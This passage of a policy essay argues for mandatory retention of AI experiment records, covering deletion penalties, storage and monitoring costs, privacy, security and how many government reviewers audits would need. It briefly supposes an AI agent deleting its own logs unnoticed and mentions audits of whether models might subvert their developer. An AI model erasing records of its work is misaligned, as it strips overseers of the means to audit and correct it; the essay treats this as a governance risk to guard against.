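Penalties have to cover records deleted before an official request for them. Otherwise a company could delete the records of failed runs every week and truthfully answer that it has none. The offence should be breaking the duty to keep records, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hide something. An agent might delete a log without any person's knowledge, but it would be fair to hold the company responsible if it had stored its logs where agents could edit them.

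In the United States, the regulator could do most of this through document demands and scheduled visits. Surprise inspections and permanently stationing staff on site would raise harder legal questions under *Burger* and *Cedar Point*.

### Cost, privacy and security

Developers will object to the cost of keeping records, but this only requires storage, and transcripts need little of it. At about four bytes per token, a transcript of five million tokens takes up 20 megabytes, so 4,000 of them would fit on an ordinary laptop, at 80 gigabytes. Saved versions of models are much bigger, so it would be reasonable to require developers to keep only those that did or underwent the work in a registered study. Monitoring requires extra computing as well. OpenAI estimates that its system, which inspects the model's activity at every token, adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors,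 Help Net Security reports.

Staff time is a more serious burden, because somebody has to explain the files and supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and following common standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail each time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, as thezvi notes, and it could agree on a format for research logs. Regulators should have a say in that format, because otherwise the companies under examination will decide what evidence gets recorded.

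Privacy is a fair concern when agents work with real users' conversations or employees' messages. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, companies may keep only the personal data they need. Many experiments involve no personal data, and a developer can often remove names from the rest.

OpenAI is also developing a system that looks for misuse in customers' data without letting its staff read the content, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). The system reports only limited signals, such as the type of activity. A regulator might use a similar system to search for suspicious runs, but it would have to read the selected runs themselves to judge a study.

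The pilot review offers a workable model for security. The evaluators used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises, and staff accompanied them on site. These measures address much of the companies' fear, reported by CNA, that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. However, the regulator would be checking the company's research on the company's own equipment, which is another reason to keep fingerprints of the records elsewhere.

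### Could a state find the people?

The strongest objection is that governments lack the staff. If a regulator examined ten studies a year at each of five companies, sampled 299 runs per study and spent two hours reading each run, it would need about 18 full-time reviewers for the reading alone. That is feasible for a body like the AI Office. The chairs of the EU Code wanted to expand its safety unit to 100 people. But to catch flaws that occur in only one run in a thousand, the regulator would need about 176 reviewers, and it might struggle to find them at any salary.

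The work also involves more than reading the samples. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years, to assess four claims about whether models might subvert their developer. That effort covers a single set of questions at one company.

A regulator could manage with fewer people by randomly selecting which studies to examine, as well as which runs. If developers can't predict which studies it will select, they have a reason to keep all of them in order. The regulator could also focus on the studies that matter most to a release or to internal use, have AI read them first, and charge the developer for the examination. The fees would let the regulator offer better pay, though they would not increase the total number of experts.

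A government that can't yet hire enough reviewers should still require companies to keep records. It can examine a stored study once it has the staff, or after an incident, but it can't recover logs that the company has deleted.
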